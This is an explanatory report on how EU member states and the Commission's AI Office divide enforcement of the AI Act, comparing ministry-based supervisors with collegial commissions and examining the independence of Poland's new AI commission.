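# Collegial commissions and ministry units as supervisors of advanced AI

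## How the EU divides the supervision of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in June 2024, and its parts have taken effect in stages since. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and credit, and sets lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic images. Most other AI carries few obligations or none. The companies that make the large models behind today's chatbots have separate duties.

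The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to supervise AI models and some of the products that run on them. The 27 member states supervise everything else, and each state decides what kind of body does the work. Some have chosen or plan to use a commission whose members vote, others a minister or an office inside a ministry, and many an existing telecoms or data protection regulator. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, calls this arrangement a hybrid model and reports researchers' worry that enforcement could be uneven because it is mostly national. The worry has some force because the work is hard. Supervisors have to understand software that its own makers cannot fully explain, and must sometimes rule against very rich companies or a police force of the same state.

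### Checking products after they are on sale

The national half of the system comes from product-safety law. Most goods in the EU go on sale without a government licence. The manufacturer of a toy or a lift checks it against the legal requirements, sometimes with help from an outside testing body, and declares that it complies. Public authorities then check products that are already on sale. This is called market surveillance, and the national body that does it is a market surveillance authority.

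The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets an authority demand technical documents, inspect premises without warning, and buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. When the authority finds a breach, it gives the company a deadline to correct it. If the company fails to, the authority must order a withdrawal (which stops the product moving further down the supply chain) or a recall (which brings it back from people who already own it), or prohibit or restrict its sale. It can also impose penalties. Officials cannot check everything, so they must choose targets by risk, based on known hazards, complaints and a company's past record. When an authority in one country finds that a product breaks the rules, authorities in other EU countries presume the same unless their own investigation showed otherwise.

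Article 74 of the AI Act brings AI into this system mainly by extending the word "product" in the 2019 regulation, for enforcement purposes, to every AI system within the Act's scope. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full current text, which includes some extra powers suited to software. These powers apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in a use that the Act lists as sensitive or in certain regulated products. An authority can get full access to the data that developers used to train and test such a system, remotely if appropriate. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and documents and tests have not settled the matter.

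Product-safety supervision does not fit AI perfectly. A toy stays the same after it is sold, but a company can change an online AI system overnight for every user, so a supervisor's check may soon be out of date. Outside testing organisations called notified bodies must check some high-risk systems before sale. In each country, a notifying authority approves and monitors these organisations.

### Models and systems

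Most of the division of labour between Brussels and the member states depends on the difference between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct kinds of task competently, and developers can build it into many different products. Marcelin gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is what people use. A chatbot, for example, consists of the model, the app or web page, the standing instructions that shape its answers, the filters, and any tools the model can use. One model can be part of thousands of systems. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and their makers have extra duties, including evaluating the model and assessing its risks.

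The Act also separates the provider, who puts a system or model on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system in the course of its work. An employer that screens applications with bought-in software is a deployer. A company that builds a system on another company's model is a downstream provider. (The Act's own definition of that term is wider, and also takes in a company that builds on its own model.)

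This layering can make it hard for an authority to find the cause of a fault. If a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause may lie in the model's training, in the instructions the tool's maker wrote, or in the way the employer set up the tool. The authority that supervises the tool can easily question its maker, but the model's maker may be the one with the answer, and no national authority supervises it in that role. The Act has two remedies. The model's maker must provide, under a written agreement, the information and technical access that the tool's maker needs to comply. An authority that cannot proceed because it lacks information about the model can also ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

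### What each state had to set up

Article 70 required every member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. A state with several market surveillance authorities must pick one as its single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, by Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role as the central address for the AI Office and for the authorities of other states.

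Article 70 requires each authority to have adequate money, equipment and infrastructure, and enough permanently available staff who between them have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The required expertise is a lot for a small country to recruit, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

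Article 70 contains almost nothing about the form the supervisory body must take. It requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", which Hungary, for one, has read as compatible with appointing a minister. Other parts of the Act narrow the choice for particular sectors. The authority that already checks medical devices, for example, normally checks the AI in them as well, and financial supervisors normally cover the AI that banks use in providing financial services. A state may depart from either rule if it ensures coordination. So even when a government sets up a new AI supervisor, several other authorities usually supervise AI alongside it. Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies, while Cyprus assigned all the functions that Article 70 requires to one commissioner.

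Many states missed the deadline. Marcelin counted eight contact points, out of a possible 27, on the Commission's public list in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national authorities under the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine states had named both kinds of authority, 12 had done so in part and six had named neither. The Commission's list is slightly unreliable, since *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight entries as awaiting final adoption at home and omits Denmark, whose law naming a contact point had been in force since August 2025. According to the same page, the Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority.

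### Who supervises what

The Commission has had sole charge of general-purpose models from the start, under Article 88. Its authority over AI systems was less clear, because the original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system made by the same company as the model inside it but did not make that power exclusive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the article in July 2026. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system if the system's maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the general-purpose model underneath. It also has exclusive competence over any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission gives that label, under the Digital Services Act, to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

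The rule about makers has exceptions, and in those cases national authorities keep the system even when one company made everything. They cover:

- AI related to regulated products such as medical devices and toys;
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity;
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions themselves provide, within limits discussed below;
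- systems for the administration of justice.

The rule about platforms has none. Both rules cover the provider of a system, and cover a deployer only when it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. An insurer that misuses an unrelated company's chatbot therefore answers to its national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions. The recitals, the regulation's introductory explanations, justify the change on grounds of coherence, because the Commission already supervises the models and, under the Digital Services Act, the big platforms.

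When a company offers a chatbot built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

If another firm licenses that model and builds a tool that sorts job applications, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the tool and the employer who uses it. Ownership decides who supervises the tool here, regardless of the level of risk. The AI Office would supervise an identical tool launched by the model's maker. It would also take over supervision of the existing tool if the model's maker bought the firm that built it, even if the code stayed the same. There is also a middle case, in which an employer could directly use a third firm's general-purpose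 chatbot for hiring, although it was not designed for that. A national authority that has good reason to think such a system breaks the rules must evaluate it together with the AI Office.

A police face-recognition system usually comes from a specialist vendor and contains no general-purpose model, so national authorities supervise it. Member states have less choice of supervisor here, because they must appoint their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU's directive on police data.

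The police exception is oddly worded, though. It covers systems that law enforcement authorities *provide*, and only so far as they fall under Article 74(6), a paragraph that deals with financial institutions and does not mention the police. Under a literal reading, if a model maker built a face-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and sold it to the police, the AI Office would supervise the maker, and the national authority would supervise the police force as deployer. The law firm Cooley summarises the reform as leaving law enforcement to national authorities, and the recitals also suggest this by reserving areas with specific sectoral supervision. The exception may simply be loosely drafted.

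### The dates now in force

The Omnibus also moved the timetable, mostly for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for new systems; the AI Office's enforcement powers and its exclusive competence over systems |
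| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

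The requirements for listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, were delayed by 16 months, and those for regulated products by a year. Under Article 111, the 2030 date in the last row applies to public-sector systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply, though Cooley's comparison presents it as the date for public-sector systems in general. Other high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules applied are exempt until their design changes significantly.

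The hiring tool's national supervisor therefore cannot enforce the main requirements until December 2027. Until then it can act on the disclosure duties and the bans, one of which covers software that infers employees' emotions at work. The EU's recitals attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and to states that were slow to appoint their supervisors. A government still recruiting engineers in December 2026 has a year left before its supervisor can enforce the main requirements.

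### One person or several, inside a ministry or outside

Most of the national designs can be classified by whether one person or a group makes the decisions, and by whether the body sits inside a ministry, where a minister can normally instruct the staff, or outside it.

EU member states have chosen or proposed different kinds of AI supervisor. In Hungary, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the supervisor is the Minister for Enterprise Development. This arrangement is called a ministry unit, as is a directorate or office under a minister. Cyprus chose its Commissioner of Communications, who also decides alone but is outside the ministries, so the office is a single-headed agency. Luxembourg has proposed its National Commission for Data Protection, and a Polish bill would create a new Commission on Development and Safety of AI. Both are collegial commissions, whose members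 decide together, usually by vote.

Groups that decide from inside the executive are rarer, but the AI Office is close to being one. Its officials work in the Commission's digital department, and in law the AI Office is the Commission, whose 27 members decide by majority but delegate a good deal to officials. Other bodies are also hard to classify. Spain's AI supervisor, for example, is an autonomous agency but belongs to the digital ministry.

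Whether a supervisor is independent is a separate question from whether a commission or a single head runs it, though people often assume that a commission is independent because it votes and that a single head is political because nobody can outvote her. A law can protect a single commissioner against dismissal and instructions as firmly as it protects a board, and a voting commission may depend on a ministry for its offices, its budget and every engineer who prepares its cases.

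## The supervisory designs member states have chosen

At least ten member states now have both kinds of authority that Article 70 requires. The Future of Life Institute counted nine in June 2026, and Germany has since joined them. Its implementing act took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). If no other state's status has changed since June, 11 have partly met the requirement and six have named neither authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Poland was close to meeting the requirement in June, when the lower house of its parliament adopted an implementing act and sent it to the upper house.

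Member states have moved slowly, though not as slowly as the first months suggested. In late July 2025, a week before the deadline, Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that 13 states had announced no authority and 21 had not submitted an implementing law.

The count also makes some states classed as clear look further along than they are, because it records only whether a state has named its authorities. Denmark is classed as clear, but its authorities can so far enforce only the AI Act's bans.

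The table places ten states by who decides and by how close the body is to the government.

| State | Lead body | Who heads it | Place in the state | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | One person | Member of the government | Government Decree 344/2025 |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | One person | Under the digital ministry | Law 467 of 2025, for the bans only |
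| France | Competition and consumer directorate (DGCCRF) | One person | Inside the economy ministry | Bill |
| Spain | AI supervisory agency (AESIA) | A director, under a governing council | Attached to the digital ministry | Founded in 2023; bill on the wider system |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | One person | Under the prime minister | Law 132/2025 |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | One person | Outside the ministries | Designation complete |
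| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT) | A council | Outside the ministries | Designation complete |
| Czech Republic | Telecommunication Office | A council | Outside the ministries | Bill |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) | A college | Outside the ministries | Bill of December 2024 |
| Ireland | Enterprise minister as contact point, beside 15 authorities | Varies by body | Mixed | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 |

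The bills in the last column were still pending in June 2026.

### Ministers and the offices beneath them

Hungary has the plainest version of a ministry unit. Government Decree 344/2025 made the Minister for Enterprise Development both market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The existing National Accreditation Authority became the notifying authority, and a Hungarian AI Council gives advice. The president of the republic appoints ministers on the prime minister's proposal, and ministers carry out tasks that the government or the prime minister sets. No law protects a minister from the cabinet's wishes in the way that one might protect a regulator. This minister also promotes business, so the same person is responsible for helping Hungarian companies grow and for fining them. Because the arrangement rests on a decree, the government can change it without asking parliament.

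Denmark's supervisor also sits under a minister, but the design tries to break the chain of command at one point. The Agency for Digital Government belongs to the digital ministry, runs public services such as the national login, and publishes guides to using AI. Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the act the Danish parliament passed in May 2025, makes the agency the notifying authority, contact point and lead market surveillance authority. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the ministry's bill with its explanatory notes, sets out how an office can belong to a ministry's hierarchy and still decide alone.

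The ministry interprets Article 70 as requiring functional independence, meaning independence in the task itself. The government therefore cannot instruct the agency on individual AI cases, on which cases to take first, or on the guidance it writes, and the agency may not ask for such instructions. The agency still takes orders from the minister in all its other work. AI cases go to an office inside the agency that already supervises with this independence under other EU laws. Companies cannot appeal decisions in these cases to the minister or any other administrative body.

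This is an easy way to get some independence, and it may work well for ordinary cases, but it protects less than it seems to. The ban on instructions appears in the ministry's notes, as its reading of EU law, while the act itself contains only the rule on appeals. Danish courts do give such notes considerable weight. The ministry also declined to prescribe how the authorities should secure their independence internally, reasoning that this would intrude needlessly because the AI Act, unlike EU data protection law, has no strict rules on how an authority is organised. The agency's director, budget and staff careers all stay within the ministry.

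The Danish act is narrow by design. The ministry wanted authorities in place for the parts of the AI Act that applied in 2025, and it split the bans among three bodies:

- The Agency for Digital Government covers manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the scraping of faces from the internet, and the inference of emotions at work and in schools.
- The Data Protection Authority covers software that predicts from a personal profile whether someone will commit a crime, and software that sorts people by sensitive traits using their bodily features.
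- The Court Administration covers the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work. When judges use AI in deciding cases, the court concerned rules on it, and the parties can appeal.

Denmark has no supervisor for the ban on live face recognition by the police, because its opt-out from EU justice cooperation exempts it from the ban.

Within their area, the authorities can enter business premises without a court order, examine a system on the spot, bring independent experts, and temporarily prohibit a system while they investigate. They cannot impose fines themselves, because the ministry made breaches a criminal matter. Instead, they report the company to the police and a court decides on the fine. A future ministerial rule may let the authorities settle simple cases with a fixed penalty if the company admits the breach.

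The agency has begun to use these powers. In September 2026 it announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

Denmark has a gap in its supervision of the rest of the AI Act. The ministry drafted a second law that was to replace the first and cover the whole act in one framework, as Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* explains. The government put that bill to parliament, but it lapsed at the March 2026 election. The disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic images then took effect in August with no Danish authority to enforce them. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected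 that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year that began in October.

The gap matters most for products outside the AI Office's remit, such as a Danish firm's customer-service bot built on a licensed model.

France plans to give the coordinating role to a unit of its economy ministry, the Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control (DGCCRF), whose inspectors already check shops, online sellers and product safety. A minister can direct the directorate's work in the ordinary way. The president appoints the heads of such directorates by decree in the Council of Ministers, and the government can replace them at any time. Under the bill, the DGCCRF would be the single point of contact and would coordinate existing authorities, many of which have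 far more legal protection than it does.

Ministers also do much of the second job that Article 70 creates, which is approving the outside bodies that test high-risk systems. In Poland, the digital minister would approve these bodies, while a new commission would do the market surveillance. Finland gave part of the approval job to two ministries, Slovenia to at least three and Ireland to two ministers. A fairly independent authority could thus supervise a company's finished product while a minister oversees the laboratory that approved it.

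### Agencies attached to the government

Spain set up its Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was law. The agency belongs to the digital ministry but has its own legal personality and statute. Its president is the ministry's secretary of state for digitalisation, a political appointee, and its governing council appoints the director on the president's proposal. The agency therefore manages its daily work separately from the ministry, but its leadership has little independence from it. The draft law would make a directorate-general for AI the notifying authority.

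Spain's AI agency, AESIA, shares supervision with other authorities. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a 2026 policy brief from the European technology think tank interface, counts seven Spanish market surveillance authorities, including the data protection agency and the central bank. AESIA leads them and represents Spain at the European level.

Italy similarly used a body that already existed for another purpose. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute credits Italy with the first national law implementing the AI Act, although Denmark's narrower act took effect two months earlier. The prime minister has overall charge of cybersecurity policy and, after cabinet discussion, appoints and can dismiss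 the cybersecurity agency's director-general. That arrangement makes sense for defending a state's networks, where a government needs quick and coordinated action, but it is a less obvious fit for judging whether a ministry's own AI system breaks the law.

Both countries have bodies with their own staff and budgets, which a directorate inside a ministry lacks. This does not make the heads of those bodies much more independent of the government of the day.

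### Regulators outside the ministries

The most common choice is a communications regulator, the kind of body that allocates radio frequencies and oversees telephone companies. According to the Institute's table, such a regulator leads supervision, or is expected to, in ten member states: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria may become the eleventh, since its broadcasting and telecoms regulator already hosts an AI service desk that the government once planned to turn into a supervisor.

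EU telecoms law already protects the heads of these regulators from dismissal without cause and bars others from instructing them on telecoms cases. A new AI office would take years to acquire such protection. Whether it also covers the regulators' AI work depends on the wording of each national law.

Member states' supervisors do not all decide in the same way. Cyprus has a single Commissioner of Communications, whom the government appoints and who holds every role under Article 70. One person could therefore approve a testing body, investigate a product that the body had passed, and explain both decisions to Brussels. A council of several members heads Lithuania's RRT, and another heads the Czech office, which makes both collegial commissions in form. Members of such councils do not necessarily vote on every case, because officials usually handle routine matters and the chair often has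 separate powers. In Germany, a special chamber inside the telecoms regulator decides some AI cases.

Luxembourg is the only state that has proposed its data protection authority as lead supervisor. The National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) decides through a college of commissioners. The Grand Duke appoints them on the government's proposal for six years, renewable once, and EU data protection law forbids anyone to instruct them on data protection matters. Of the designs in the table, this one starts with the most legal protection and the clearest practice of deciding as a group. It has also been among the slowest to progress. The government introduced the bill in December 2024, and the European Commission listed Luxembourg's contact point as provisional.

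Other states give their data protection authority a smaller role, as Denmark does. The Dutch draft of April 2026 would have the data protection authority coordinate jointly with an inspectorate for digital infrastructure, which would be the contact point. Pinto found that data protection authorities usually appeared in the early designs as one market surveillance authority among several, and that some governments left them out. Hungary's has no lead role either and appears in the Institute's table only as the body that protects fundamental rights.

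A few states fit none of these groups well. Latvia's consumer protection centre is its contact point. Malta chose its Digital Innovation Authority, and Slovakia has proposed an Office for Digital Integrity.

### One authority or fifteen

The number of supervisors is a separate choice from the form of the lead body. A minister or a commission could be the only supervisor or one of a dozen.

By early 2026, 19 member states had named or proposed authorities, and interface found that 17 of them divided market surveillance among several bodies. France planned 14, Ireland and Latvia had 13 each, and Sweden 11, while Germany and Hungary had only two each. Only Lithuania, which chose the RRT, and Poland, which is creating a new commission, had a single authority for everything. Cyprus arguably belongs with them, since the Institute lists only one market surveillance authority there.

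The number of authorities in a country depends on how they are counted. Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025) and the Institute both give 15 for Ireland, while interface gives 13. For Hungary, the Institute lists only the minister.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies in 30 countries (the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In September 2026 it classed 67 per cent of the countries as federated, 26.7 per cent as centralised and the rest as undecided.

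The survey's centralised share comes to eight countries, which it names as Spain, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta. Lithuania, Poland and Cyprus are missing, though they have concentrated the work most. The list includes the Netherlands, where a draft law would divide supervision among ten authorities, and Spain, which has seven. The category seems to capture whether a country has one prominent lead body, which is useful to know but is a poor guide to how many supervisors a company may meet. Interface's count is better for that, even though it is older.

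Ireland has tried to get some benefits of both. In September 2025 the government designated existing regulators as market surveillance authorities, each for its own field, and made the enterprise minister the temporary contact point. It also planned a National AI Office, with a target opening date of 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Institute still listed the office as expected. The office will coordinate the regulators, take over from the minister as contact point, provide technical expertise, and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. It will have no market surveillance powers. A small regulator with one AI case a year could then borrow an engineer instead of hiring one, but the office could not order that regulator to act.

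The main argument for a single authority is that AI specialists are scarce. Few want to work for a government at government pay, and several regulators recruiting at once would bid against each other. Poland's digital ministry made this argument for its new commission, adding that one specialised body would cost less than building AI expertise in every existing regulator. A single body may also notice patterns that separate regulators miss, such as the same faulty model causing trouble in both hiring and loan software. Companies would also have only one regulator to deal with. KL's *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the association of Danish municipalities' response to their government's second bill, called for a clear and unified structure because several market surveillance authorities could create confusion. Municipalities have a direct interest in such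 a structure because they are both public authorities and large users of AI.

Dividing supervision among sectoral regulators draws on expertise they already have. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous false negative looks like in a cancer scanner, and a banking supervisor knows how lenders assess risk. A central AI body would have to learn both or consult those regulators. interface takes this trade-off from research on financial supervision, where countries have long argued over whether one authority should supervise banks, insurers and markets. The AI Act's default rules for medical devices and banking lean towards dividing supervision.

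The two arguments seem to apply to different kinds of work. A central AI office will rarely have the medical knowledge to judge whether a scanner is safe for patients, while a medical regulator will rarely have the skills to find out why a large model behaves differently after an update. In the second case, a model maker that only the AI Office supervises also holds much of the evidence. Ireland's plan fits this division of labour better than either extreme, if its office gets the engineers it needs.

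### Why states chose as they did

Nearly every government started from the bodies it already had. Pinto saw this pattern before the deadline, and by early 2026 interface found that Poland was the only state creating a wholly new institution as its sole authority. Existing regulators have offices, payrolls, lawyers and inspection powers, and a government can give them a new task without a long argument over a new budget. Poland's finance ministry opposed a separate agency, arguing that the AI Act does not require one. The Danish ministry justified its choice of three bodies by citing their experience.

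The legal route also affected speed. Hungary acted by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, which a minister signs, so neither had to wait for a parliament to approve the choice. Bills were more vulnerable to elections. Denmark's bill fell with an election, and Germany's draft from before the 2025 election was replaced by one that the cabinet adopted only in February 2026. The legal route does not fully explain the differences in speed, since Italy, Finland and Slovenia all brought laws into force between October 2025 and January 2026.

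A minister can create a supervisor quickly by signing an order, but its role can be removed the same way. Such a supervisor may also lack powers that only parliament can grant, such as the power to enter premises or impose penalties.

Governments had little legal reason to seek more independence than their existing bodies had. The Danish ministry, for example, concluded from Article 70 that it did not need to reorganise anything. Choosing the data protection authority would have brought strict protection of independence, but it would also have given the work to a body that is often short of staff and that companies may see as hostile to new uses of data. Many of these reasons are about what was convenient in 2025, when the only task was to enforce the bans, but the same bodies will have to check high-risk systems from December 2027.

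## Poland's commission and Germany's chamber

Poland and Germany both adopted laws in July 2026 that give some or all AI supervision to a group whose members vote. Neither group has its own staff, so each borrows people whom another organisation employs, pays or manages. Poland's new commission relies on a unit of the digital ministry, and Germany's chamber relies on the staff of the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator it belongs to.

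Both laws protect the members' independence. That protection is weaker if the staff who read the documents and test the software answer to someone else, because members who meet from time to time can rule only on what the staff bring them.

### How Poland's bureau became a ministry unit

Poland's new Commission on Development and Safety of AI is known by its Polish initials, KRiBSI. The digital ministry first consulted the public about a supervisor in April 2024. According to the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the government's written reasons for the bill, a large majority of respondents wanted a new body. The ministry had also looked for an existing institution with the legal status and staff that the AI Act requires, and found none. The competition, telecoms and data protection regulators had all recently taken on demanding duties under other EU laws.

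Poland's September 2025 draft proposed a commission to take decisions and a separate bureau for daily enforcement. According to interface, which traced the drafts, the bureau was to have 100 staff by 2027, and the arrangement would have cost 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years.

Poland's finance ministry opposed a separate agency and first wanted a unit of the digital ministry to supervise AI. It later suggested placing the commission inside the telecoms regulator, roughly as Germany has done with its chamber.

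The digital ministry then sent two versions of the bill to the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers, which prepares decisions for the full cabinet. One version kept the bureau as a separate legal entity. On 12 February 2026 the committee approved the other version, in which the digital ministry serves the commission directly. The planned staff fell to 70 and the ten-year cost to about 278 million zloty.

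A January draft gave the commission's chair exclusive authority over personnel matters in the new unit. After comments from other parts of government, the late-February draft left those powers with the ministry's director general, its most senior civil servant, who only had to cooperate with the chair.

Parliament kept this arrangement. IT w Administracji reported that the Sejm, the lower house, held its first reading on 29 April. The Senat (2026), the upper house, adopted 25 amendments on 25 June. The official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, published the enacted text, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), on 27 July as item 1003.

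| | Draft of September 2025 | Draft of February 2026 | Act of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the daily work | Separate bureau | Unit of the digital ministry | Unit of the digital ministry |
| Planned staff in 2027 | 100 | 70 | No number in the act |
| Cost over ten years | 448 million zloty | About 278 million zloty | At most 248 million zloty |
| Who controls personnel | The bureau, outside the ministry | Director general, in cooperation with the chair | Director general, in cooperation with the chair |

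The act allows less spending than the February draft, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same costs. Article 126 caps spending at 9.3 million zloty in 2026 and 23.7 million in 2027. The 2027 cap is little more than half of the 43.6 million a year in the first plan. After 2028 the cap grows by about 3 per cent a year, which may only cover rising pay and prices. The digital minister monitors the spending, and if it is at risk of exceeding the cap, the commission's chair must reduce the commission's costs.

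Even so, a unit of 70 people would not be small by European standards. It would be more than twice the size of Spain's AESIA, which had about 30 staff in mid-2025 by interface's count.

### What the ministry still controls

Under Article 43, the ministry provides the commission's offices and administration. The commission can authorise staff of the ministry unit to act in its name, but the members must rule on infringement cases themselves. The act declares the staff independent while they do this delegated work, though their careers still depend on the ministry. The act does not make the chair their employer, and it has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the chair and the director general over whom to hire or promote.

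In its written reasons, the government goes further and promises that the unit's staff will answer to the chair, but Article 43 has no such rule. The government also says the digital minister cannot be the supervisor because the AI Act requires a supervisor independent of the government administration. That argument is awkward because the bill put the supervisor's entire staff in the minister's own ministry.

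The commission relies on the digital ministry for more than its permanent staff. Only an employee of the unit can lead an inspection. For technical help, the commission can call on bodies that the digital minister runs or supervises. It must normally ask seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases, and it pays a flat fee of 1.5 per cent of an average monthly salary each time. A ministry employee may also represent the commission in court. The KRiBSI website lists the commission at 27 Królewska Street in Warsaw, which is also the address on the digital ministry's letterhead.

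Some of this simply saves money. A seven-member body has little need for its own payroll office, and a state research institute that already studies AI safety is a sensible place to find an engineer. The risk is that the ministry has other interests. The digital minister can fund AI research and development under the same act, and also approves the outside bodies that test high-risk systems. If the commission wanted to investigate a project the ministry had funded, it would have to use the ministry's employees.

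*The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński 2026), a short version of the interface study, examines whether legal guarantees of independence can make up for this kind of administrative dependence. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not for an Austrian data protection commission with a similar arrangement, though under stricter rules than Article 70 of the AI Act.

### Who sits on the commission and how they vote

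KRiBSI has seven seats. The chair and two deputies hold paid posts there and may take no other job except in teaching or research. They may not belong to a political party or a trade union. Four outside members come from other regulators:

- the competition and consumer protection office;
- the financial supervision authority;
- the broadcasting council;
- the telecoms regulator.

The data protection authority has no seat, which is surprising given the AI Act's preference for such authorities in supervising the police. Ministers can send non-voting representatives to meetings.

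The four outside members resemble ex officio members, who sit on a body because of a post they hold elsewhere, but each regulator names a person, who need not be its head. The act declares these members independent in their commission work but gives them no pay for it, no fixed term and no protection against recall. A regulator could apparently replace its member after a vote it disliked. That would be reasonable if the members were delegates who bring their regulator's knowledge and views, but it fits badly with their declared independence.

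Decisions need a simple majority in an open vote with at least five of the seven members present, and the chair's side wins a tie. If the chair and both deputies vote together, the outsiders can defeat them only if all four vote against them, because the chair wins a three-to-three vote. The outsiders can also prevent a vote if at least three of them stay away, which breaks the quorum.

The leadership will probably be united more often than not, because the chair appoints both deputies. The chair must pick them after an open competition, from a shortlist of up to three candidates. A five-member panel draws up the shortlist, and the chair names two of its members. Deputies serve for five years, and the act lists no grounds for dismissing them. They are employed "by appointment" under the Labour Code, which normally lets the appointer end the appointment at any time. It is unclear how far the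 five-year term overrides that rule.

The chair has much firmer protection. The Sejm elects the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody can serve more than two terms. The Senate has a month to object, after which its silence counts as consent. Candidates need a master's degree, a significant record in AI and three years of management experience in the digital field. The Sejm, again with the Senate's consent, can dismiss the chair early only for:

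- a conviction for an intentional crime;
- a court ban on holding senior public posts;
- a breach of the rules on outside jobs and conflicts of interest;
- resignation;
- loss of Polish citizenship;
- an illness that prevents the chair from working for more than three months.

The grounds for dismissing the chair do not include poor performance or unpopular decisions. If the chair breaks the rules on conflicts of interest, a request for dismissal must come from the Social Council for AI, an advisory body of 9 to 15 unpaid members. The commission chooses them from candidates nominated by groups such as business chambers, trade unions, universities and charities. The chair therefore has a vote in choosing the members of the council that can request the chair's dismissal.

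This protection is weakest when the chair's post is vacant. If the chair dies or the Sejm dismisses them, the digital minister decides which deputy takes over. The act sets no deadline for electing a successor, so a divided parliament could leave the minister's choice in place for a long time.

### The first chair and the first weeks

In September 2026 the Sejm, with the Senate's consent, elected Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry, as the commission's first chair. The impact assessment for the September 2025 draft, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), had named her as the contact for the bill. She was then director of the ministry's research and innovation department.

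Twenty-two civil society groups called for an open process to choose the chair, which the act does not require. It does require a public advertisement, a selection panel and a published result for the two deputies, who have less power and whom the chair appoints.

An insider was a practical choice because Parliament had two months from the act's entry into force to elect a chair, and an official who had worked on the bill would need little time to learn it. Her career is not evidence that she will defer to the ministry, but it matters more here than it would at a body with its own staff, because the chair will have to bargain with the ministry's director general over personnel. An outsider might find it easier to complain in public when the bargaining fails.

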